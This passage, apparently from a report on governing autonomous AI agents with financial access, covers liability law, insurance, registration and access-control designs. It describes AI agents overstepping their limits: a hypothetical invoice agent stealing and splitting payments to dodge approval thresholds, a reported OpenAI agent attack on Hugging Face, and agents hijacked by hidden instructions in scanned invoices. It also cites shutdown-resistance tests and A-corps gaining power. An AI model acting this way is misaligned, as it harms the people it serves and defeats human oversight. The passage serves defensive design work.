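A small firm would run out of money long before the end of a 48-hour vote, but an agent with access to hundreds of clients' accounts might not run out. The figures also leave out the time before anybody notices the problem. If noticing it took three hours, the agent would spend another $180,000 in every case, and the difference between a five-minute and a ten-minute revocation would hardly matter.

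A spending cap reduces the loss more than faster revocation does. With the $10,000 budget from the owner's mandate, the agent would run out of money after ten minutes, and the revocation vote could take a month without adding to the loss.

The theft from Beanstalk showed why voting delays are useful. A two-day delay gives token holders time to notice a malicious proposal and withdraw their money. But if the contract applies the same delay to every change, including revoking access, a dishonest agent keeps its access for two more days.

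### What no revocation recovers

Revocation applies only to future actions. If the agent has copied the firm's supplier prices, closing the ledger will protect next month's prices but not the ones already copied. Zhou and Zhang point out that a refund can sometimes make up for an unwanted purchase, but nothing can reverse an unauthorised disclosure.

Payments are easier to put right, but only if someone can get the money back. A bank may be able to reverse a transfer or persuade the recipient to return it. On a blockchain, even a successful freeze only keeps the money where it is. IBTimes UK notes that the issuers' freezes after the Binance theft did not automatically return anything to the exchange or its customers.

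It may also be unclear whether a payment went through. Suppose an agent submits a $500 payment, the connection fails, and the owner then revokes the agent's mandate. The revocation stops the agent from trying again, but the bank may already have made the payment. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the $500 as possibly spent until the bank confirms whether it paid. Otherwise, a replacement agent might pay the same bill again.

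Those to whom an agent has passed access can also keep it after the agent loses its own. Checking the chain of grants stops sub-agents that received signed credentials, but not someone who got a password from the agent. Under the token rule, an accomplice who had received the agent's membership tokens could still get in after the accounting service blocked the agent.

### The case for relying on the contract

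If so much harm is irreversible, limits set in advance matter more than the power to intervene later, and contracts can enforce such limits well. A correctly written contract would apply a spending limit to the two-hundredth payment of the day exactly as it did to the first, and would refuse every payment after the expiry date. People are less consistent, as Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed. With a cap of $10,000 in any 24 hours, losses during a 48-hour vote would be about $20,000 instead of $2.88 million, even if nobody was watching.

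Supporters of contracts without administrators can also argue that the power to stop an agent is itself dangerous. *Bridging Immutability with Flexibility* (2025) warns that upgrades controlled by a single party create a single point of failure, open to misuse as well as error. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) considers it a sign of bad governance if one key controls upgrades to a system with thousands of users. The council that took the stolen ether from KelpDAO's attacker did so without the signature of the account that held it. Anyone who gained that power could use it to take an honest firm's money.

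The Binance theft shows that protecting the keys may not be enough. The exchange's initial investigation suggested that the attackers submitted withdrawals from an engineer's laptop, and it found no evidence of a leaked private key. The Korea Times quotes Binance as saying that the attackers manipulated the system for approving transactions, so the transfers avoided the normal controls.

These arguments are fairly convincing for small payments. If the firm puts $10,000 into a contract that pays only 14 approved suppliers, at most $500 at a time, and returns the rest at the end of the month, it might reasonably prefer no administrator. It would know the largest possible loss in advance, and nobody could use an administrator's key to take the money.

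These limits protect the ledger less well. The agent may need only one visit to copy every supplier's prices, so a cap of ten visits a day would do little good. An expiry date of 30 November would help, but if the firm discovered the copying on 3 November, the agent could keep reading new invoices until the 30th. The firm would need someone who could close the ledger the day it discovered the copying.

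## Finding who is responsible

Closing the ledger would stop the copying, but the firm would also want somebody to pay for the damage. Suppose the accounting service admitted the dishonest agent because the agent held enough membership tokens, and no principal had signed a mandate for it. By the time anybody noticed, the agent had sold the firm's supplier prices and paid 40 false invoices of $499 each, a total of $19,960.

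To recover this money, the firm has to find out which agent acted, identify the person or company behind it, and show that they or somebody else must pay. A signed mandate would have given the firm the agent's key and a link to the signer, so the firm would mainly have had to show who must pay. Without one, it can get stuck at any of these steps. It may know the agent's blockchain address but not who owns it, or which company ran the agent but not which of the company's thousand copies made the payments. Even if the firm knows all of this, the owner may have no money.

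### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

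Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need in such a case. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human principal, so that a court can ask whether that person did anything wrong. Banks similarly check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agents themselves.

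Thin identity would be enough for the firm if one operator ran every agent involved. Even if five copies of the dishonest agent had read the ledger, the firm could sue that operator without knowing which copy made the payments. But Arbel and colleagues point out that even operators who mean no harm would prefer their agents to be hard to trace, because a trace exposes them to liability. Starting a new copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company.

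Attribution can take time even when the operator is a well-known company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI could search its own records, but if an anonymous operator ran the invoice agent, the firm could not count on anyone to search that operator's records.

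Arbel and colleagues think that holding people liable will not be enough, however well the law identifies them. They compare an AI agent to an employee who attacks somebody at work. The employer may be liable if it hired or supervised him carelessly, but the employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. An AI agent may likewise make decisions that a careful principal could not have predicted or watched. If the agent itself stood to lose something, it would have a reason to avoid causing harm.

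For this to work, courts have to know what to punish. Seizing the wallet of the copy that paid the false invoices would deter the other four only if the loss set back their goals too. The copy might have run for just ten minutes, or its operator might since have replaced its model and instructions. Researchers also can't yet reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted a shutdown more often when the prompt stated that the machine held their only copy. This suggests a model may treat the loss of one copy among many as less serious.

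In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is more doubtful about giving AI agents incentives. He quotes other legal scholars who observe that robots don't necessarily care about money. A developer could build an agent that did, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control, because the agent might put its own earnings before its user's interests. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should influence it. That seems plausible for an agent that pays for its own server, but less so for a copy that runs briefly on somebody else's account. Either way, the invoice firm would gain more from thin identity, because it needs a defendant who can pay $19,960.

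### Contracts that no person reviewed

Some of the agent's acts may be contracts. Suppose it also ordered a year of document scanning in the firm's name for $6,000. In most of the US, the firm could not get out of the order just because nobody there had seen it. Nearly every state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law. Under the version in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms.

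The scanning company would still have to prove that the agent was the firm's. The Minnesota rule does not require human review, but it applies only to electronic agents "of the parties". An agent that entered the ledger with purchased tokens is not obviously the firm's, even if it put the firm's name on the order.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, published by the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025), lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated system's action is. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person "who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result does not by itself change this, so a firm whose agent ordered 70 boxes of paper instead of 60 could not disown the order on that ground alone.

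More extreme surprises are an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier can't rely on an order that the firm could not reasonably have expected if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. An order for 60,000 boxes from a firm that normally buys 60 would probably qualify.

The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. The *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, can be applied sooner, because businesses can put rules similar to the model law's into their own contracts or the terms of an online marketplace. A task market could, for example, require every bidder to accept responsibility for anything its agent did with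 a registered key.

Such terms would bind the market's members but not the firm's suppliers, who never agreed to them. The model law's default rule has a different gap, because an agent that has outlived its owner and spends its own earnings may have no person who uses it.

### Agency law as a guide

For the theft itself, the firm would turn to the law on wrongful harm. Agency law has well-developed rules about when one person must pay for what another did on their behalf, but they do not apply directly to AI agents. Kolt notes that under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the US rules, both principal and agent must be people, organisations or other bodies with legal capacity. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that both sides must consent to the relationship, which current AI agents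 can't do. Kolt therefore uses agency law as a guide to what new rules might look like.

Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the authority the principal gave, or if the principal later approved it. A principal is also liable if carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising the agent caused the harm. The second rule would help the firm more, because nobody authorised the false invoices. An operator who set no spending limit and ignored a week of alerts was arguably careless, even if he never wanted his agent to steal.

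But liability for an agent can also depend on how much control the principal has, and this could reward neglect. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. Auctions, scores and token rules would let many parties use this excuse. The operator could argue that he left the agent alone, and the accounting service could argue that it only wrote a rule.

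Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. By that standard, the accounting service is a strong candidate, because it could have capped payments or checked who ran each agent, and it probably has more money than a stranger with 1,000 tokens. But a court might then make a large company pay mainly because it is large. The ability to prevent the harm should probably count for more than resources, since making people pay for losses they could not have avoided gives them no useful incentive.

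The *Restatement* limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. That unpredictability might matter less in the invoice case, because a service that opened its clients' ledgers to anyone who bought tokens could easily foresee that some buyer would be a thief, even though nobody could have known that this agent would pay 40 false bills of $499.

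Agents that hire other agents add another difficulty. A human agent generally can't appoint a subagent without the principal's consent, except in an emergency, and must answer to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent has no legal capacity to answer for an agent it hires, so a person further up the chain would have to do so. Gabison and Xian also warn against making only the coordinating agent liable, because nobody would then have an incentive to improve the agents below it.

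### Whom the firm could sue

The most obvious defendant is the operator, the person or company that ran the agent. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents operators, and anyone else who developed, modified or used the AI, from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on January 1, 2026.

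The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows a defendant to argue that he did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The firm would also need a legal basis for holding him liable, such as the state's long-standing rule that people must pay for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The statute seems most useful against an operator the firm has already found. Labour unions supported the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

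It is less clear whether the statute covers the accounting service. The service did not develop the agent, and it could argue that it only gave the agent access and did not use it. A court might disagree if the service relied on such agents to do its clients' bookkeeping.

In the EU, an operator may also have a duty to keep a person in charge. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor, override and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

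Under the EU AI Act, an agent that reconciles invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assesses whether people can repay a loan probably would. A lender that let a token rule select such an agent would still have to give someone the power to stop it. Regulators could fine a lender that failed to do this, but the Act does not itself give victims a right to compensation.

The firm could also sue the developer. Gabison and Xian explain that US product liability is strict, so a victim can recover from companies along the supply chain without proving that they were careless. This would help the firm if a defect in the agent caused the payments. But courts have to decide whether the agent is a product or a service, and US product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses. The developer could also argue that its model worked as designed and the operator told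 it to steal.

A developer sometimes has more influence over an agent than its user realises. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms or advertisers, whose interests an agent serves alongside its user's. If an agent kept choosing a supplier that paid the agent's vendor a commission, the vendor would have shaped the purchases, and it would be unfair to blame only the user. But the user might struggle to prove the vendor's influence, because it could be hidden in the agent's training.

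If the dishonest agent had won its access at auction, the firm could sue the market operator for selecting it carelessly. The operator would probably reply that it only introduced an independent contractor. Gabison and Xian note that a hiring party is not normally liable for a contractor's wrongs, and that courts look at both the contract and the degree of control. An operator that chose the winner, issued its credentials and could cancel them would have more trouble arguing that it only made an introduction.

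Token holders are harder to hold responsible if their tokens only give access to ledgers, because holding a membership token does not involve running the service. That changes if a DAO runs the service and the tokens carry votes. US courts have been willing to treat such organisations as legal bodies even when their members never registered them.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a US financial regulator accused a DAO of running an illegal trading platform. The DAO had no registered office, so the regulator delivered its complaint through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its online forum. In December 2022, a federal court in California accepted this method of delivery and ruled that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. The DAO never defended itself, so the June 2023 judgment ordering it to pay $643,542 is a weaker precedent than one reached after a full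 trial.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned the token holders themselves. An investor who had lost money on the DAO's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms that held them. In November 2024, another judge of the same court found that the investor had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the debts. He let the claims against three of the firms continue because the complaint described their part in running the DAO, but dismissed the claims against the fourth because the complaint contained too little about its role. He was ruling only on the allegations, before anyone had presented evidence.

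These cases would help the firm most if some large token holders were well-known companies. If a DAO of 5,000 anonymous addresses ran the accounting service, the firm might win a judgment against it and still find nobody to collect from.

If an ordinary company ran the service, it would be the easiest defendant to reach, since it has an address and a contract with the firm. The firm could argue that the token rule broke a promise to keep the ledger confidential. But the contract may cap what the company has to pay. If the cap is one year's fees, a firm that paid $100 a month could recover at most $1,200.

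The firm may share the blame if it knowingly opened its ledger under the token rule. A court that found it 25% at fault could reduce its compensation by $4,990, leaving $14,970. Its suppliers might also sue it over the leaked prices, claiming that it failed to protect them.

### Liability without consent

Someone can be responsible for what an agent did even if nobody signed for the agent, because much of the law on liability does not depend on consent. A driver who injures a pedestrian never agreed to pay for the injury, and the investment firms in the Lido case had not signed up to be partners. A signature records a principal's consent, which matters for deciding what an agent was allowed to do, but a court can find an operator careless without a signature.

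Maritime law allows claims against a ship itself. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a precedent for AI agents, because it developed to deal with vessels that moved between jurisdictions and had distant or unknown owners. However, a port can hold a ship and a court can sell it to pay the debt, while an agent may have no property, or only cryptocurrency that no court can reach.

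The missing signature therefore matters mainly because it would have been evidence of who is responsible. To recover its money, the firm needs to connect the agent to somebody whose assets a court can reach. A key that the agent's vendor registered, a payment from a bank account or a hosting bill might provide the connection. If the agent had put up a deposit, the firm might collect that instead of damages, but only if the contract paid it to victims. If the agent's wallet is empty and its owner is dead or untraceable, a court can still declare the firm's claim valid, but that will not get the firm its money back.

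Victims will tend to sue whoever let the agent in if they can't find anyone else. The accounting service could then become liable for agents it knows nothing about, which gives it a good reason to abandon the token rule and ask each agent for an identifiable principal. But the threat of lawsuits only affects services that courts can reach, so a smart contract without an administrator would keep admitting agents.

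### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of owners who can't pay. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing a $20,000 loss in a year, and its owner can spend $300 on a safety check that reduces the chance to 1%. The check lowers the expected loss by $800, so it is worth buying. The table shows what the owner would expect to pay in three situations, assuming the insurer charges exactly the expected loss.

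| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can pay the whole loss | $1,000 | $500 |
| The owner's company has only $2,000 | $100 | $320 |
| The owner must insure the whole loss | $1,000 | $500 |

The company with only $2,000 has no financial reason to buy the check, because most of the loss would fall on the victim. Compulsory insurance restores the incentive and provides money for compensation.

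It works only if the insurer can tell whether the owner bought the check. Insurers would also need loss records, which do not yet exist for many kinds of agent and can go out of date whenever a vendor changes the model. Many agents may also fail together. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a $20,000 loss, the insurer would expect to pay about $200,000 a year. If they all ran on one model and a single flaw affected them all, it would owe $20 million at once.

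A dishonest operator would have little reason to buy insurance, so services would have to refuse uninsured agents. This would also exclude some honest newcomers. Chaffer and colleagues, who include insurance in their proposals, argue that insurance also depends on other legal infrastructure. For instance, an insurer has to know which agent it is covering and whether that agent has caused losses under another name.

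### Registration

A register would connect each agent to a person or organisation before anything goes wrong. If the accounting service admitted only registered agents, the firm could look up the dishonest one and learn whom to sue. Kolt describes a related proposal to give agents identifiers and keep logs of their activities. The logs would help show whether that agent made the 40 payments, which a register alone cannot do.

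Chaffer and colleagues want each agent's identity to be permanent, like the AgentBound Tokens in Chaffer's earlier proposal, so that an owner can't escape an agent's debts by abandoning its identity, the way a fraudulent business abandons a shell company. But as with reputation scores, the owner might register the same model again as a new agent, so the register would have to check the owner too.

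Even an ordinary company's owners can be hard to identify. Arbel and colleagues point out that many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it, and that companies formed in the US are currently exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government. If a register accepted such a company as an agent's owner, a firm trying to trace the agent might find only an office address. Some owners could also pay strangers to register in their place.

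A strict register would reduce the privacy of honest users. Someone who runs an agent to sort her own email should not have to publish her name, and a public list could reveal which companies use agents for sensitive work. A sensible compromise might be to require registration only for agents that handle other people's money or data, and to let courts but not the public see who owns them. Agents based abroad would remain a problem, although services could refuse those without a registration they recognised.

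### Legal personhood

Legal personhood would make an agent, or a group of agents, a party that victims could sue. Chaffer and colleagues treat it as a practical tool that doesn't depend on whether an AI has feelings or moral rights. Companies are already legal persons in this sense.

The most detailed of these proposals is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which Arbel and colleagues designed to provide both thin and thick identity. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Its owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate.

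Thin identity follows from the ownership rule. If an invoice A-corp bought scanning services, the scanning company could use the certificate to find the A-corp's human owners, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. An AI manager that wants to keep the A-corp's money for its own goals will avoid sharing control with agents whose goals differ. A-corps that choose badly whom to share control with will lose their money and fail, so the survivors should have fairly consistent goals. The survivors would also have a reason to obey the law, since paying damages would leave them fewer resources for those goals.

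This argument about survival is theoretical, and it depends on courts catching enough wrongdoing. If they rarely did, the most successful A-corps might be those best at hiding it. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Such businesses could also move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could control access to things A-corps need, such as US markets and computing power.

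Personhood could also protect owners at victims' expense. Suppose the owner of the dishonest invoice agent had placed it in an A-corp that held $2,000. If he had taken reasonable care, the firm could recover at most $2,000 of its $19,960. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would help, but either requirement would make an honest A-corp more expensive to start.

In the longer term, an A-corp's managers might behave lawfully until they had enough money and influence to stop doing so, and many successful A-corps could gradually move economic power away from people. Human owners provide some protection, but if they receive regular profits, they may not look closely at how the A-corp earns them.

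The certificate also helps more with contracts than with theft. A scanning company that wants an enforceable contract can refuse an order that comes without a certificate. An agent that copies supplier prices doesn't need its act recognised as lawful, so it would have good reason to withhold the certificate. The accounting service could prevent this by requiring the certificate before it opened the ledger. The firm would then know which A-corp to sue, unless the thief had used a stolen certificate.

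## Designs that keep people in charge of automatic access

An accounting service that insists on an identifiable owner can still use markets and scores to help choose agents. It only has to stop treating a high score as enough for access. Suppose the owner of the invoice firm signs a mandate for payments of up to $500, and the service sets its own limit by the agent's score, as under graduated authority. The agent then gets the smaller of the two limits:

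$$L = \min(L_{\text{owner}}, L_{\text{score}})$$

Suppose an owner signs a mandate that lets her agent pay up to $500, and the service applies either that limit or the amount the agent's score earns, whichever is lower. If the score earns $50, the agent may pay $50. If the score earns $5,000, the agent may still pay only $500. If the owner signs nothing, her limit is zero, and even a perfect score gives no access. *Provable Authority*, ChainIT's white paper, has a general form of this rule, in which an agent's authority is the intersection of all the constraints on it, "never their union". A rule based only on scores or tokens works like a union, because it lets agents without a mandate gain access through their score or tokens.

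### Access that must lead back to a person

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build an intersection of this kind into access-control software. Their system stores facts such as "the owner may read the ledger" and "the owner has delegated to the invoice agent" as links in a graph. When an agent asks for access, the system looks for a valid path through the links. The set of people and agents with access to a resource is

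$$H \cup (D \cap S)$$

where $H$ contains the people whom the existing rules admit, $D$ contains the agents to which one of those people has delegated, directly or through other agents, and $S$ contains the agents with an active session in the right scope, such as the firm's November accounts. An agent has to be in both $D$ and $S$.

Ibrahim and Li prove that every agent admitted this way has a chain of delegations leading back to a person who has the access herself. The proof depends on the system keeping people and agents as separate types, so that no agent can start a chain. It also assumes that the links are true, so anyone who could write a false link into the graph could let an agent in.

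The owner could still hold an auction under this system. She would delegate access to the market's software, which would delegate it to the winner. She could make her delegation expire on 30 November, or make it valid only while the agent's score stays above 90, so that the score could end the agent's access but never grant it. Ibrahim and Li demonstrate only time conditions, but the same mechanism can support others.

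She could also limit the depth of the chain. With a limit of 0, the recipient of her authority can't pass it on, and with a limit of 1 it can go one step further. A limit of 1 would suit the auction, because the market's software could delegate to the winner but the winner could not delegate to a cheaper agent. Ibrahim and Li explain how to encode such limits but leave them out of their core model. They also leave out approval by several people, because the underlying rules have no general way to count approvals. Another trusted component would have to count them.

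The owner revokes access by deleting her link, and every agent that depended on it fails its next check. The system also prevents some of the damage from hijacked agents. If a scanned invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the firm's bank details, the agent that reads scans may try to follow it, but it has no link that allows it to change anything. This protection fails if the agent can reach the accounts without going through the check.

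The extra checking takes little time. Ibrahim and Li simulated a document-sharing service with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 links. Adding agents raised the median time for a check from about 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks became much slower, but someone paying an invoice would not notice the delay. Keeping the graph accurate probably takes more effort than running the checks. The design also assumes a central system that everyone involved trusts, which is realistic inside a company but less so between the firm and its bank.

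### Checking authority just before the payment

A bank outside the firm's systems needs evidence it can check for itself, and a signed mandate does not show that the signer is still authorised. ChainIT's protocol therefore checks the firm's current record just before the money moves.

The white paper's example is a company called Acme, whose finance director, Jane, may approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. She lets an agent pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When the agent proposes to pay a routine invoice for $3,800, the protocol works as follows:

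1. Software writes the payment's details in a fixed format and computes a hash of them. A change to the amount, the payee or the destination account would produce a different hash.
2. The system confirms that this is the registered agent, that Jane's grant is still valid in Acme's record, and that the payment falls within it.
3. It reserves $3,800 of the monthly budget.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this hash only, and expires within minutes.
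5. An adapter at the bank or payment company recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the two match, it uses up the credential and makes the payment.

The agent never holds the login to Acme's bank account. It can prepare a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, but Jane and a second approver must both approve the same hash of the payment details. If a fraudster changes the vendor's account number after Jane has approved, the hash changes and her approval no longer applies. Her approval doesn't raise the agent's own limit, which stays at $5,000 for the next payment.

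For routine payments, the system may rely on a saved copy of the record instead of a live one, as long as the copy is recent enough:

$$t - t_{\text{copy}} \leq \min(A_{\text{risk}}, A_{\text{policy}})$$

Here $t$ is the current time, $t_{\text{copy}}$ is when the record's keeper issued the copy, and the two limits are the maximum copy ages that the payment's risk level and the organisation's policy allow. If the limits were 60 and 15 minutes, a 20-minute-old copy would fail. A valid copy could still miss a revocation made ten minutes earlier, so payments to new payees and other high-risk payments require a live check.

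A market could choose agents for Acme, but an agent that won an auction could not get past step 2 unless somebody at Acme had granted it authority. The organisation, its human approvers and the adapter can each stop a payment. Compared with access by score or token, this design restores an identified principal with current authority and keeps a detailed record of what she approved.

ChainIT's design would take considerable work to adopt. Banks' existing systems do not generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so each would need an adapter or an extra authorization step. Five ChainIT executives wrote the white paper, which describes an architecture but does not report how well it performs. It lists risks that would remain, including an approver being deceived about an invoice, approvers colluding, and a break-in at ChainIT's own systems.

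### When a platform may refuse an agent

Neither design helps if the accounting service refuses all outside agents, perhaps because it sells one of its own. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether to allow them. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have a program do what she may already do by hand, and nothing more. The account remains hers, and she must be able to revoke the permission.

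Their economic model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests first, and then they bargain over the gains. If the platform can veto agents, the user and the provider can achieve nothing without it, so they expect a poor bargain and invest less. If the user has an unconditional right to bring her agent, she and the provider can achieve something worth $v$ without the platform. Each of them then gets $v/6$ more from the bargaining, and the platform gets $v/3$ less. But the provider doesn't bear all the harm its agent might do to the platform and other people, so it invests too little in safety.

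Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. In the model, an agent's expected harm falls as its provider invests more:

$$K(i) = \frac{\rho_0}{1 + \rho_1 i}$$

Here $i$ is the provider's investment, $\rho_0$ is the expected harm with no investment, and $\rho_1$ measures how effectively investment reduces it. The platform must admit the agent if $K(i)$ is at or below a published standard, and may refuse it otherwise. With $\rho_0 = 0.15$, $\rho_1 = 2$ and a standard of 0.0305, the provider must invest at least 1.96 to guarantee admission. The table compares the three arrangements in the model's units.

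| | Platform decides | User decides | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Total welfare | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
| Shortfall from the best possible result | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not estimates for any real market. The results are also not fully consistent, because the paper lists an expected harm of 0.020 for an agent that only just meets the standard of 0.0305. At that standard, providers might need a subsidy or another incentive to seek certification. In a simulated shopping market, reduced risk accounted for only about 1% of the gain, and nearly all the rest came from more productive investment. The model therefore supports the case against arbitrary vetoes better than it supports the claim that certification makes agents safe.

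In the invoice firm's case, the accounting service could not turn away a certified agent merely because it is software. The service could suspend the agent for documented violations, such as reading another client's data, overloading the server or continuing after the owner revoked its permission. In an emergency, the service could act before a full review but would have to record its reasons and set a time limit. The agent's provider would get notice of the problem, a chance to fix it and a right to appeal.

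Certification concerns only admission. The agent would still need the owner's authorization, so a certified agent with no client would have no right to enter. Zhang and Xu also want certificates to be specific to a task, so a certificate for reading invoices would not cover paying them.

### Can the payment happen without a human?

Adding safeguards does not guarantee that a person takes part in a payment, because the agent may have another way to make it. *AuthorityLens* offers a way to check this, which starts with an outcome, such as a supplier receiving $820, and identifies the groups of participants that could bring it about. A group is a minimal sufficient coalition if it can produce the outcome but could not if any member were removed. If a bank's case handler can make payments directly, the handler alone is such a coalition, but if a reviewer has to approve each payment, the two form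 one together.

The method looks at what a system allows in practice, which can differ from what its settings suggest. OpenCode, a coding agent, has a Plan setting that blocks ordinary file editing by the main agent. *AuthorityLens* tested OpenCode on 599 outcomes and found that Plan allowed the same 537 as the less restricted Build setting. Under both settings, a single participant was enough to produce each of the 537 outcomes.

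The paper measures how far a system divides authority by finding the smallest coalition that can produce each possible outcome, then averaging the sizes of those coalitions. This average does not distinguish people from models. When Codex is set to ask for approval, 279 of its 597 possible outcomes require both the agent and the user. When it is set to approve requests automatically, the same number require two participants, but the second is another model, so both settings score 1.467.

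A stricter test is whether every coalition contains a person. This is not one of the paper's measures, but it follows easily from its definitions. If $\mathcal{H}(x)$ is the set of minimal coalitions for outcome $x$, and $P$ is the set of people, the outcome passes if

$$C \cap P \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } C \in \mathcal{H}(x)$$

A rule fails the test if even one coalition includes no person. The table applies the test to three rules for the invoice agent. In the first column, the agent may pay any invoice within its monthly budget, and in the others, someone else must approve each payment above $500.

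| Outcome | No approval | Owner approves | Model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier receives $312 | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Supplier receives $820 in one payment | Agent | Agent and owner | Agent and model |
| Supplier receives $820 in two payments of $410 | Agent | Agent | Agent |

A single payment of $820 passes the test with the owner's approval but fails with the model's, although the coalition is the same size. The outcome that matters is the supplier getting $820, and under all three rules the agent can arrange that alone by splitting the sum into two payments of $410. To prevent this, the bank could require the owner's approval once the total paid on one invoice exceeds $500. The agent could still make the first payment alone, but the second would need her approval.

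The $312 payment fails the test under every rule, but nothing is wrong with it if the owner has signed a mandate for such payments. *AuthorityLens* treats permissions already in force as part of the system's configuration, so it does not count the person who granted them as a participant. It therefore makes sense to also apply the test to an earlier outcome, the agent getting permission to pay.

Under the owner's mandate, the agent can get this permission only if she takes part. Under a token rule, an agent with enough money can buy the tokens without anyone's help. Under an open reputation threshold, an agent could qualify with only the help of a program that writes false reviews. A reasonable standard would be that no agent can gain access, or take a large or irreversible action, unless a person takes part.

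The test's accuracy depends on how complete the list of coalitions is. If an investigator overlooks a way to make a payment, the owner may appear necessary when she isn't. A software update can also change the results, so *AuthorityLens* reports its findings for particular versions of each product.

### Sponsors and proof of a person

If the invoice market is open to agents from anywhere, it could require each one to have a human sponsor before it bids. ChainIT's register comes close to this. Its entry for each agent lists the agent's organisation, the responsible party or role, its software and the tools it may use. The entry identifies the agent, but a separate grant determines what it may do. A sponsor is therefore not automatically a principal, and she could vouch for the invoice agent without authorising it to pay anybody.

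Like other forms of registration, sponsorship would mainly help the firm identify who is responsible. The entry should preferably name a person as well as a role, because "head of procurement" identifies nobody while the post is vacant. If the sponsor leaves or dies, the agent's access should lapse until somebody replaces her.

*Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes another project, DNSid, which would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an existing internet domain name and backed by cryptographic proof. The design comes from a division of the domain-registry company Identity Digital, which has submitted it to the internet's main standards body. Cerf, who co-designed the protocol that connects the internet's networks, joined the project's advisory council in July 2026.

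DNSid could help the firm confirm that an agent belongs to a vendor whose website it already knows. But a domain may belong to a company with hidden owners, and a valid domain does not show that anyone authorised a payment. If a registrar did not check who was buying, an agent with its own money might buy one.

Proof of personhood would show that a unique living person is behind an agent, ideally without revealing who that person is. ChainIT checks an individual's identity using official records, biometrics and a test that a live person is present. To prove uniqueness, an issuer would also have to establish that the person did not already have a credential under another name.

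Proof of personhood would be most useful for reputation scores, because it could limit each person to one rating per agent. An owner who needed three false ratings would then have to recruit three people instead of spending a few cents on transaction fees. An operator whose agent had cheated a client would also find it harder to start again with a clean record. But the proof would do little for a firm after a theft, because the firm can't sue somebody whose name it can't learn. A court might be able to order the credential's issuer to reveal the name, but only if the issuer had kept it. The proof also doesn't show that the person is in control, since she may have rented out her credential or let an agent use it.

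### Costs, privacy and exclusion

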